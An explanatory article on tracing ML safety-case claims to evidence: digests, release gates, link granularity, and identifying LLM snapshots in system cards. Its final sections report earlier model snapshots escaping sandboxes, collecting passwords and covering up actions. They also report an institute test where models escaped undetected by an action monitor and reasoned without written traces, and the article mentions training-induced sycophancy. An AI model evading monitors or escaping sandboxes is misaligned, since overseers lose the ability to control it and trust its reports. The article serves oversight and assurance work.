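OpenLineage is a standard for tracking data as it moves through a pipeline. Its *Object Model* distinguishes a job, such as the clinic's test program, from a run, which is one execution of that job with its own identifier. Each run has input and output datasets. OpenLineage identifies a dataset by its name, which comes from its physical location, and a version is available only where the data store defines one. The example in OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility*, a job that copies rows from one tax table to another, gives the input table's name and columns but nothing that would show whether the rows had changed since. A team that needs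 exact versions therefore has to add digests of the data.

It can do so with a custom facet, OpenLineage's term for an extra block of information. The argument node's identifier can go in another custom facet, perhaps under the key `clinic_argumentNode`. That facet should hold a list of identifiers, because a new facet replaces any earlier facet of the same name on the same item. If two claims rely on one result and the pipeline sends their identifiers separately, only the later one is kept.

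in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, takes the opposite approach to names. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about particular artifacts. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each artifact, or "subject", must have a digest, while its name is optional. Programs match subjects purely by digest. Everything else goes into a part called the predicate, whose format depends on the type of statement. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla suggest putting the digests of the tested artifacts in the subject, and the measurement, decision rule, contract and context in the predicate.

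The clinic would also have to put the node's identifier in the predicate. An in-toto format for test results has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the names of tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. That format fits a set of named tests better than a count of 18 misses in 3,000, so the clinic would probably define its own.

In-toto treats two sets of digests as matching if any one digest in them matches. The methods it recognises include MD5, for which people can construct two different files with the same digest, so the clinic should accept only SHA-256 or something equally strong.

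SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, defines an in-toto predicate for recording how a build platform produced an artifact. Because a branch name can later refer to a different commit, the record in SLSA's example keeps both the branch the user asked for, `main`, and the exact commit it referred to at the time. But the list of inputs only has to be a "best effort", even at Level 3, where the record's other requirements are strict, so the build may have used inputs that aren't listed.

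| | PROV | OpenLineage | in-toto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | Entity that the test used | Input dataset | Subject |
| Test of 14 March | Activity | Run | Described in the predicate |
| Result | Entity that the test generated | Output dataset | Part of the predicate |
| Exact version | Digest, if the clinic adds one | Version, if the data store has one | Digest, always required |
| Argument node | Attribute of the clinic's own | Custom facet | Field in the predicate |

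The identifier should be permanent, wherever it is recorded. If an editor renumbers the diagram and E1 becomes E4, a signed record that cites E1 can't be corrected without signing it again. The clinic could give each node an identifier that stays the same when its label changes. E1 in the safety case also has to cite the digest of its evidence record. With links in both directions, a reviewer can find the test behind a claim, and an engineer who changes the weights can find the claim that the test supports.

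### When a stored result is valid for a new release

Once records contain digests, a program can decide whether an old result still applies. In the model that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set out, a candidate is a proposed release, identified by the digests of its artifacts, its deployment context and the policy under which the team built it. The policy lists the mandatory checks and gives each one a contract. A stored record is valid for a candidate if it meets six conditions:

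1. Its signature is genuine and comes from a signer whom the policy permits for this check.
2. Its contract digest matches the check's current contract.
3. Its context digest matches the candidate's deployment context.
4. It lists exactly the declared dependencies, and the digest of each one matches the candidate's.
5. It is no older than the maximum age for this check.
6. Its status is "pass".

If the clinic lowers the cut-off for "urgent", the configuration file gets a new digest and E1 fails condition 4. E2, the dose test, also fails because it used the same file. E3 remains valid because the coverage report depends only on the fine-tuning data, the list of message types and the counting script. Condition 4 works only if the candidate includes digests for the test sets and scoring scripts as well as for the parts that the clinic deploys.

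A policy can relax the comparison for a particular check, for example by ignoring formatting changes in a configuration file. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla require such exceptions to be part of the policy, where a reviewer can question them.

The candidate as a whole is admissible if it is linked to the policy now in force and has a valid record for every mandatory check. Each record is linked to the contract for its own check rather than the whole policy, so the clinic can tighten the rules for the dose test without invalidating the result of the urgent-message test.

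### When reuse gives the same decision as rerunning everything

Reuse saves work, but it would be a poor bargain if it let through releases that a full rerun would have stopped. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that the two approaches lead to the same decision under four conditions. The most important concerns two sets. For a check *k*, let D(*k*) be its declared dependencies, and let D\*(*k*) be the smallest set of inputs whose values can change its verdict. The declaration is sound if

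D\*(*k*) ⊆ D(*k*),

which means that everything that can change the verdict is on the list. Extra items do no harm beyond some unnecessary reruns. The four conditions are:

1. The declaration is sound for every mandatory check.
2. The team identifies every declared input by digest, or compares it under an explicit rule for what counts as the same.
3. Each check gives the same verdict whenever its declared inputs are the same, or else both approaches apply the same statistical decision rule.
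4. The release gate, the program that allows or blocks a release, enforces the requirements for admissibility.

Checks without a valid record run again under either approach, so they cannot cause a difference. If a check has a valid record, its declared inputs have not changed. Soundness means that no other input can affect the verdict, so a rerun would give the stored verdict.

The argument holds fully for checks that always give the same answer. The statistical alternative in condition 3 is weaker than it looks, because using the same rule gives both approaches the same standard but can't guarantee the same decision each time. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, a rerun on the same 3,000 messages might produce 21 misses instead of 18, which would be a fail under the clinic's unchanged rule.

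The model also does not limit repeated attempts. A failed record is never valid, so the clinic would run the test again at its next attempt. If the assistant's answers vary, this brings back the problem of hidden trials. The clinic should keep the records of failed runs so that a reviewer can count the attempts.

### Why the gate must not rely on the planner

Reusing results requires a component, which Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call the planner, that compares the new candidate with the old one and selects which checks to run again. Many teams release automatically once every scheduled job has passed, so safety depends on the planner's selection even though nobody decided that it should.

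Suppose the clinic retrains the assistant, and a fault in the planner makes it skip the urgent-message test. The dose test runs and passes, so every scheduled job has succeeded, but nobody has measured how many urgent messages the new weights miss. To catch this, the gate has to work out the mandatory checks from the policy itself and compare the digests in E1's record with the candidate's. The new weights' digest differs from the `9c41…` in the record, so the gate blocks the release.

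Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that this separation works in general. The requirements for admissibility refer to the candidate, the policy and the records, not to the planner's output. A faulty planner can therefore cause unnecessary reruns or block a good release, but it cannot get a release through without a valid record for every mandatory check.

They built a gate of this kind and compared it with two weaker ones. The planner-reliant gate released a candidate if every scheduled check had passed. The signature-only gate looked for a signed, passing record for every mandatory check and for the current policy, but ignored who had signed each record and which versions it described. All three gates correctly released two candidates that reused results legitimately, and blocked one that had honestly failed a check. Nine further candidates contained a fault or a manipulation:

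| Fault or manipulation | Planner-reliant gate | Signature-only gate | Full gate | What the full gate checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a necessary rerun | Released | Released | Blocked | Artifact digests |
| Evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked | Context digest |
| Someone edits a failed result to "pass" | Released | Blocked | Blocked | Signature |
| Model team signs its own test result | Released | Released | Blocked | Permitted signers |
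| Evidence is too old | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Age |
| Policy changes before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked | Policy digest |
| Team declares a lower risk level | Released | Released | Blocked | Context digest of the risk assessment |
| Nobody ran a mandatory check | Released | Blocked | Blocked | List of mandatory checks |
| An undeclared dependency changes | Released | Released | Released | Nothing |
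| **Blocked** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** | |

The planner-reliant gate succeeded only once, because the planner detected the expired evidence and reran the check, and the new run failed. The signature-only gate blocked the edited result but accepted a genuine signature from the wrong team and genuine evidence about the wrong dataset.

These scores do not measure how often each gate would fail in practice. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the full gate and the nine scenarios, eight of which correspond to something the gate checks. They assume that nobody has stolen a signing key and that permitted signers report honestly, so results from a test server that miscounted would pass all three gates. The comparison still shows that a signature on its own is a weak guarantee. With nine mandatory checks, the full gate nearly always took less than half a millisecond on a laptop.

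The clinic can store the gate's decision as another piece of evidence. SLSA's *Verification summary* provides a format with fields for the verifier, the time, the policy and the digests of the attestations used. The digests are optional, but the clinic should include them so that a later reader can see what evidence the gate used to approve the release.

### Why the missing dependency passed all three gates

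In the one scenario that the full gate released, the stored result came from a fairness check, which compares how a system treats different groups of people. Someone then changed the definition of the groups. The result depended on that definition, but the check's list of dependencies did not include it.

Every condition for validity still held. The signature was genuine, the record was recent, and every digest on the list matched the candidate. Condition 4 compares only the declared dependencies, D(*k*), and the definition belonged to D\*(*k*) but not to D(*k*). Nothing triggered the planner to rerun the check, and a stricter gate would not have helped, because a gate can't check the digest of an undeclared file.

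The same could easily happen to E1. Suppose the assistant marks messages as "emergency", "same day" or "routine", and the scoring script reads a separate file that lists which marks count as a miss. E1's record includes the script but not this file. If the clinic decides that a "same day" mark on an urgent message is also a miss, the count might rise from 18 to 60, well over the limit in G2. The stored record would still be valid and the gate would still accept 18. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found such gaps in many public machine learning pipelines. To close this one, the clinic has to add the file to E1's declared dependencies, which it can do only after someone notices that the script reads it.

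## Choosing how fine the links should be

Adding the missing file to E1's declared dependencies would repair one link. The clinic also has to decide how much each link should cover, which engineers call its granularity. E1's record covers the whole configuration file, so changing any line invalidates the test, even if that line doesn't affect how the assistant sorts messages.

Egyed, Biffl and colleagues point out in *Determining the cost-quality trade-off for automated software traceability* (2005) that the major software standards require trace links without saying how detailed they should be, although the level of detail greatly affects what the links cost and how well they show the effects of a change. Projects therefore make their own rules. The *Traceability concept* of Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, requires links to single requirements for any work that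 affects safety. *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) describes a power and automation company whose engineers have to name each source file they will modify.

### Six levels of detail

A link in a machine learning project can point to any of six levels:

| Level | Example at the clinic | Changes it can tell apart | Cost of recording it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release 14 of the assistant | One release from the next, but not what changed between them | One label per release |
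| Pipeline step | The training step | A change to training from a change to testing | Someone has to divide the pipeline into steps and state the inputs and outputs of each |
| File | The configuration file | A change to this file from a change to another | A program computes the digests, but someone has to list the files |
| Single setting | The cut-off for "urgent" | A new cut-off from a new log level in the same file | Someone has to record which settings each test depends on |
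| Data subset | Training messages about chest pain | New messages about chest pain from new messages about prescriptions | Someone has to define the subsets and label every message |
| Data sample | One patient's message | A change to this message from a change to another | Every message needs an identifier, and a program has to log each use |

Common tools already handle steps, files and settings. In DVC's *Defining Pipelines*, a step consists of a command and the files it reads and writes. DVC reruns a step if the digest of any of these files has changed, and if the step's output changes, it also runs the later steps that use it. A step can also list single values from a settings file, so that changes to other values in that file don't trigger a rerun.

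If an engineer adds a setting but forgets to put it on a list of this kind, later changes to it go unnoticed. The clinic could instead list the settings that its tests may ignore, such as the log level, and treat every other setting as relevant. A forgotten entry would then cause an unnecessary rerun instead of a missed one.

Links to data can be finer still. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a method for tracing single values within a record through the steps that prepare data for training. Recording what happens during training takes much more time and storage. *ProvQML* (2026) captures lineage while a program fits simple regression models. In its slowest case, a spam classifier with 57 input features, fitting took 273 seconds with lineage capture and 54 seconds without it. A model of bicycle hire with only three features produced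 5.2 million rows of lineage.

### Three commits at the clinic

Suppose the clinic makes three commits, one after another:

- **Log level.** An engineer edits the configuration file so that the assistant writes more detail to its logs. Its replies stay the same, so none of the evidence is affected.
- **System prompt.** A clinician rewrites the standing instructions to the model, which are in the same configuration file. The assistant may now sort messages differently and answer differently when someone tries to elicit a dose, so E1 and E2 are both out of date.
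- **Helper file.** An engineer edits a small program that converts the assistant's raw replies into urgency marks. E1's scoring script imports this program, but E1's record lists only the script. The dose test does not use it, so only E1 is out of date.

Precision and recall measure how well a set of links handles these commits. Precision is the share of flagged items that the change affected. Recall is the share of affected items that the links flagged. The three commits affect three items of evidence in total, counting E1 twice.

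| Links | Log level | System prompt | Helper file | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence truly affected* | *0* | *2* | *1* | | |
| Release | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Declared files | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Declared files and imported code | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Single settings | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
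| Single settings and imported code | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Release-level links miss nothing because they flag all the evidence every time, including the coverage report, which none of the commits affects. Links to declared files cause fewer false alarms but miss the helper file.

The middle rows show two different improvements that are easy to confuse. Linking to single settings instead of files removes the false alarms about the log level but still misses the helper file. Adding imported code catches the helper file whether the links are to files or to single settings. A team that only makes its links finer will miss as much as before, but may believe its links have improved because it gets fewer alarms.

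The perfect score in the last row depends on the choice of commits. If the engineer had only renamed a variable in the helper file, these links would still have flagged E1. They would also have missed a real effect if the extra logging had slowed the assistant enough to make some requests time out.

### How much precision finer links gain in practice

In *Names Are All You Need*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) measured a similar trade-off in ordinary software. They took 500 commits from 10 Python projects and recorded which test files ran the changed code. On average, a commit affected about 19% of the test files. They then compared methods for choosing which tests to rerun.

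A file-level method that followed every import never missed an affected test, but its precision was only 21%. Importing one part of a Python package also runs set-up code in the packages above it, and that code often imports more files. As a result, the average test file imported 83% of a project's source files, and almost any edit triggered almost every test. Another file-level method, which ignored some of these hidden imports, skipped more tests but missed at least one affected test in 23% of commits.

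Wang and colleagues' own method works at the level of functions and variables. It starts from the names that appear in a test, finds every piece of code with one of those names, adds the names used in that code, and continues until it finds nothing new. If it reaches any changed code, it runs the test again. Because many unrelated functions share a name, it also uses the context or earlier test runs to rule out some matches. Its precision was 67%, and it caught every affected test in 99.6% of commits. The analysis took about 10% as long as running every test, but total testing time still fell by 46%.

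These results suggest that following imports file by file could flag E1 on nearly every commit if its scoring script imports a large shared package. The clinic could keep the scoring code in a small, separate package, which would be simpler than analysing functions. Machine learning pipelines may also have fewer tangled imports. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that adding imported code to the declarations of public pipelines caught most previously missed changes with little extra rerunning.

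Making links finer than the function level may not be worthwhile. *Fine-Grained Assertion-Based Test Selection* (2024) selected individual checks within test methods instead of whole methods, which saved about one second on average.

### Why a missed item matters more than a false alarm

A false alarm makes the clinic run a test unnecessarily. If an item is missed, a claim still depends on a result that no longer holds, and nobody has any reason to check it. For example, because the file that lists which marks count as a miss is undeclared, the release gate could go on accepting a count of 18 misses when the true number was 60.

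The clinic should therefore look for links with full recall first, then improve precision only as far as it can without reducing recall. But false alarms also do harm, because if every commit flags everything, staff may start to approve the flags without reading them.

### The bottleneck at training

Finer links work well for settings because each setting affects the running system directly. Training data affects the system only through the weights, which limits what finer links to the data can achieve.

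Suppose the clinic adds 40 messages about repeat prescriptions to its fine-tuning data and retrains the assistant. The weights get a new digest, so the clinic has to repeat E1 and E2, and it also has to update the coverage report, E3. Links to single messages would identify the 40 additions exactly, but the clinic would still have to redo all three items, just as it would with one link to the whole dataset. Nobody can tell from the 40 messages whether the assistant now treats chest pain differently.

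Training on narrow data can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of that data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they became misaligned outside programming too. Even harmless training material, such as an outdated classification of birds, caused unexpected changes. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such failures can occur even when the narrow data is only a small fraction of the model's training data. Ordinary training also has side effects. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that teaching models to follow instructions makes them more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

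*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows the bottleneck in an experiment with simulated robots. Each robot task used a chain of four neural networks, for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers trained four versions of each network and tested the effect of replacing one version with another. Under a strict standard that counted any replacement without an improvement as a failure, 24 of 48 replacements failed.

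They then applied a method that chooses tests by checking which files have changed. It could not separate the good replacements from the bad ones using either source code or weight files. All the versions came from identical training code, so checking the source code selected no tests and would have accepted all 24 failures. Checking the weight files selected every test, because every replacement had a different digest.

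Testing each network on its own worked better. Comparing the old and new versions' scores gave the right answer for 36 of the 48 replacements. A full test of the whole chain was right equally often, but it allowed a drop of up to five percentage points, so it accepted some small failures. A combined method used the full test only where the two versions had similar scores, and was right 39 times with half the effort of testing everything. These networks each did one narrow job, so the results may not carry over to a language model. But they support the general point that once the weights have changed, a short test of the new model is more informative than a more detailed record of how it was made.

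### What fine links to data are still good for

Links to data subsets or single samples remain useful for three purposes.

Some claims, such as G4, are about the data itself, so the weights do not affect whether they are true. If the 40 new messages are all about prescriptions, links to subsets show that only one of the 12 counts in E3 has to change.

Patients may also ask the clinic to remove their messages. With a link for each message, the clinic can find every dataset that contains it and every version of the weights trained on it. Deleting the message from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on the weights, so the clinic may also have to retrain the model and then repeat E1 and E2. The clinic can use the same links to check that no message in E1's test set was in the training data.

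Finally, the clinic can use them to decide what to test first. After adding messages about prescriptions, it could start with the test messages on that subject and stop at once if the results are bad. If the early results are good, the clinic still has to run all of E1 and E2, because the change may have caused harm elsewhere. Labels for an artifact's subject can also help match a change to the claims it concerns.

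### The domain coverage model

A team that links data to a requirement in subsets first has to decide what the subsets are. Aravantinos and Diehl propose a domain coverage model in which the subsets are parts of the requirement's domain, such as the roundabouts in an urban area. Engineers link each part to the requirement and each sample to its part. The model can cover labels as well as inputs. For a network that locates pedestrians, the parts might be different positions in the image.

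Writing the model also exposes disagreements about the requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl ask whether a stretch of motorway inside a city's limits counts as urban. Without the model, two engineers could collect data for months before discovering that they had different answers.

Choosing the size of the parts is hard, and Aravantinos and Diehl offer a rule of thumb. If too many samples belong to one part, it is too broad and the link explains little. If too few do, it is too narrow and the team will never collect enough data to cover the whole domain. They do not define "too many" or "too few", and leave each project to set its own limits. Engineers may have to see some data before they can choose well, so Aravantinos and Diehl let them revise the model afterwards.

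The clinic's 12 message types are a simple domain coverage model. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains 6,000 messages, including 2,900 labeled "new symptom" and 3 labeled "insulin pump alarm". "New symptom" is too broad, because the clinic could have hundreds of messages about rashes and none about chest pain without the report showing it. "Insulin pump alarm" is probably too narrow, unless such messages are dangerous enough to justify collecting more. G4 also needs a minimum number of examples per type, because otherwise the clinic could say that three messages cover a type.

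For test data, the clinic can calculate the minimum number of messages it needs for each type. If the assistant misses none of *n* urgent messages of one type, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for that type is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1%, the clinic needs about 300 urgent messages of that type, even if the assistant misses none. E1 has 3,000 messages, so 12 types of equal size would have only 250 each. The clinic can support its 1% limit for urgent messages as a whole, but not for each type. Training data has no such formula, because the number of examples a model needs depends on how hard the type is to learn.

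### FG-Trac: following single samples

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, take links to the finest level in the table. Their system, FG-Trac, adds logging to a training pipeline without changing the model. It keeps five logs:

- an identity log, which replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 digest
- a role log, which records whether each sample was for training, validation or testing
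- an attention log, for models that combine several kinds of input, which records how much weight the model gave to each kind
- a contribution log, which stores estimates of how much each training sample affected particular predictions
- an action log, which records times, computing costs, model versions and the main events in training

The contribution estimates come from an existing method called TracInCP. At several points in training, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights so far. For each checkpoint and each sample, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that sample would change if each weight increased slightly. The influence of training sample *s*ⱼ on the prediction for sample *s*ᵢ is

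I(*s*ⱼ → *s*ᵢ) = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, *s*ᵢ) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, *s*ⱼ), summed over the checkpoints *c*,

where θ_c is the weights at checkpoint *c*, ℓ is the error and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. In a model with only two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (3, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. The score is positive because adjusting the weights to reduce the error on one sample would also reduce it on the other. Gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1) give −1, so learning from one sample would make the model slightly worse on the other.

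FG-Trac combines the digests of all the log entries in a tree until one digest remains, called the Merkle root. It publishes only this root, on a blockchain. Changing an entry afterwards changes the root, which reveals the edit. A person who wants to know how a model used their data submits their hashed identifier, and FG-Trac releases the entries only if they still match the published root.

Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on an image classifier and on a model that predicts autism or ADHD from brain scans and personal details:

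| Dataset | Samples | Time per pass through the data, without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Size of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s (+2%) | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (autism) | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s (2.48 times) | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 (ADHD) | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s (2.93 times) | 0.48 GB |

Accuracy and prediction time hardly changed. The logs take up about 20 kilobytes per photograph but over a megabyte per person in the autism data, so the number of samples alone is a poor guide to storage needs.

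The influence scores take the most computation, and the amount grows with the number of checkpoints, training samples, samples under investigation and weights in the model. Chen and colleagues did not test a large language model. If the clinic's assistant had 8 billion weights, the gradient for one message at one checkpoint would have 8 billion entries.

The scores are also less certain than the logs. Chen and colleagues checked whether they looked sensible. For example, a picture of a deer had a strong positive influence on other deer and a weak negative influence on frogs, cats and horses. To measure a sample's effect exactly, a team would have to retrain the model without it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that even this comparison is unreliable, because randomness in training also changes the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of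 Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) says that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

Influence scores can still help engineers find bad data. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples affected when a small language model refused requests. Retraining without some of the examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. If the clinic's assistant missed a message about chest pain, similar scores could help engineers find a mislabelled training message. But the scores could not show that the other 2,999 results in E1 would stay the same after engineers corrected the label.

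FG-Trac also relies on the operator to log honestly. The Merkle root reveals whether an entry was changed, but not whether the operator failed to log one. If the clinic used ten-digit patient numbers, anyone with the log could also recover them from their hashes by hashing every possible number and finding the matches. The clinic should therefore include a secret key in the hash calculation.

### A rule for each type of node

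Finer links are worth recording only if recording them takes less effort than they save in later tasks, a condition Heindl and Biffl set out for links in *An Initial Tracing Activity Model to Balance Tracing Agility and Formalism*. They studied a project at an Austrian bank, where 124 requirements and 700 test cases made 86,800 possible pairs to consider. They concluded that starting with coarse links and adding detail when a change requires it can offer a good balance. *Value-Based Requirements Traceability* draws on three case studies and similarly advises companies to create links quickly and refine the valuable ones later.

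For a safety case, this advice needs one restriction. A coarse link may cover more than necessary, but it must not leave anything out. With that condition, the type of node largely determines the level:

| Node | Level to link to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about behaviour (G2, G3) | One exact result file | The claim depends on the result, and the evidence record holds the other links |
| Evidence from a behaviour test (E1, E2) | Whole files for weights and test sets; single settings for the configuration; scripts with all the code they import | Any change to the weights can affect any behaviour, but many settings affect none |
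| Claim or evidence about data (G4, E3) | Data subsets, and single samples where people can withdraw their data | The claim concerns the content of the data |
| Context (C1) | Whole files | C1 has to identify the deployed system exactly |
| Assumption (A1) | The single rule or measurement that could prove it false | Most changes to the registration rules have nothing to do with age or language |

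When the clinic compares C1 with the versions in E1 and E2, it can ignore the same harmless settings it ignores for the tests. If nobody knows whether a setting is harmless, the clinic should treat it as relevant and run the test again.

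## Linking claims about large language models to snapshots and test runs

A digest of the clinic's tuned weights identifies only one part of a language model product, but a claim can depend on any of the other parts. When a model runs on a supplier's computers, its users don't even have that digest.

### The parts of a deployed language model

Apart from the weights, people write or choose every part themselves, often in different teams.

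| Part | What it does | A change that could break one of the clinic's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Fixes the weights | Retraining makes the assistant miss more urgent messages (G2) |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each message | A clinician deletes the line "never state a dose" (G3) |
| Tools | Let the model look things up or take actions | Access to prescription records lets the assistant quote a patient's dose (G3) |
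| Filters | Block or alter inputs and outputs | An engineer switches off the output filter (G3) |
| Sampling settings | Control how the model picks each word and, in some products, how long it reasons first | A higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, causes occasional wrong marks (G2) |
| Scaffolding | Prepares each request and handles the reply | A new length limit cuts off the end of a message, where the patient mentions chest pain (G2) |

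### How the same weights can make a claim true or false

Suppose the clinic repeats the dose test with the output filter switched off and counts 40 failures in 5,000 attempts, or 8 per 1,000. G3 allows fewer than 1 per 1,000, so this result contradicts the claim, although the result with the filter on supports it. Both tests use the same weights, with digest `9c41…`, so if E2 linked only to the weights, an assessor could not tell which test it described.

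Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two products as "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for approved customers. A claim that these tasks are blocked may therefore be true of Fable but not of Mythos.

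When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that uses the same weights with its own system prompt can't assume it will get the same improvement.

Even a careful document can leave unclear which configuration was tested. Anthropic's summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but the evaluations section describes it as a model "which has no safeguards". Anthropic may have turned off all safeguards for some tests, or the second phrase may be loosely worded. A reader needs to know which is true before applying those results to the version of Mythos that customers use.

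Developers often test one configuration and argue that the result also holds for another. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, and reasoned that because both were the same underlying model, "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar". How well such an argument works depends on the claim:

| Test result | Claim about another configuration | Does the result carry over? |
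|---|---|---|
| Mythos lacks a dangerous ability | Fable lacks it too | Usually, because the extra safeguards only restrict what the model can do |
| Fable blocks a dangerous request | Mythos blocks it too | No, because Mythos may lack the safeguard that blocked it |
| Mythos seldom deceives its users | Fable seldom deceives its users | Probably, but this assumes that safeguards and system prompts don't affect deception |
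| A version without safety training can do something harmful | Fable's users can get it to do the same | Not necessarily, because training or filters may prevent it |

In a safety case, the assumption in the third row should have its own node, linked to both configurations. That way, if Anthropic gave Fable a different system prompt or new tools, someone would know to review the assumption.

### Tests on snapshots that nobody released

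Developers save many snapshots during training and release only a few. Anthropic's rule for the 5.1 card is that results come from the final snapshots "unless otherwise specified". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two products as the same underlying model. The same rule probably applies to the 5.2 card, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between that card's opening section and earlier ones. The rule is a useful default, but readers still have to check each result for exceptions.

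Outside testers often get versions of a model other than the released one. Anthropic gives them "different iterations of the model", such as versions with and without harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. These iterations have different weights, so a result from one of them supports a claim about the released model only with a further argument.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the model's release date, but the findings date from 23 September (METR, 2026). In its fuller report on Anthropic, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that a later version followed. The findings may well hold for the released model, but a safety case that cites them should link to the September snapshot and give a reason to think that later changes don't matter.

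Code names make it harder to link a claim to a specific model, though developers may have good reasons for using them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers two internal models identified only as Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant it for internal use only. Outsiders can read the argument about such a model but cannot test the model.

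Using one name for two snapshots can also mislead people. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that Claude Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger April version that Anthropic released to selected partners. Some benchmark tests used the early version, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity ability. People who concluded that Mythos Preview was no great advance were right only about the early version.

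The confusion can carry over into later comparisons. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model generally did better than "an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview". If this was the weaker version that Epoch AI describes, we can't infer much from the comparison about whether Mythos 5 was better than the released Preview. Readers can at least raise this question because METR specified that the checkpoint was an early one. The table at the start of Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview usefully includes a row for "Relevant AI model", but the row should contain a snapshot's identifier as well as the product name.

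Results from earlier snapshots can still be useful evidence. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that earlier versions of the model escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), collected passwords and deliberately covered up their actions. The final version did these things much less. A safety case that linked only to tests of the final snapshot would leave out these earlier results, which show what problems to look for.

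Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a broader version of this point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general models) for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In such a case, the developer argues that a system is safe because tests of the finished product found no problem. In aerospace, the argument also rests on engineering decisions made throughout development. To argue this way about a language model, a developer would need to link the argument to each training decision and to the snapshots before and after it.

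### The UK institute's tests of a pre-release model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before release, sometimes clearly names the version it tested. In a study of whether models sabotage safety research, AISI tested Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and "pre-release snapshots" of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, likewise identify one of the four models they tested as a pre-release snapshot.

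On 2 December 2026, AISI published new results from tests of this kind in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Monitors are usually other AI models that watch an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

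In one test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for another recent model, code-named DERWENT, whose owner AISI did not disclose.

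A safety case that cited the 45% would have to record several conditions with it:

- The researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.
- The figure is for the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.
- The monitor could not read the model's reasoning.
- The figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of the total.

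The last condition changes the number a great deal. If the model made an attempt in 36% of runs and succeeded in 45% of those, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is better for a claim about what the model can do, and the 16% figure is better for a claim about how often it would obey such an instruction and succeed. Neither is the rate for the released model with its safeguards on, which might refuse more often.

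The same tests show why claims about a monitor also need a link to the model snapshot. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A claim that "the monitor can read the model's reasoning on hard problems" might have been reasonable for those models but false for GPT-6 Astra, even with the same monitor.

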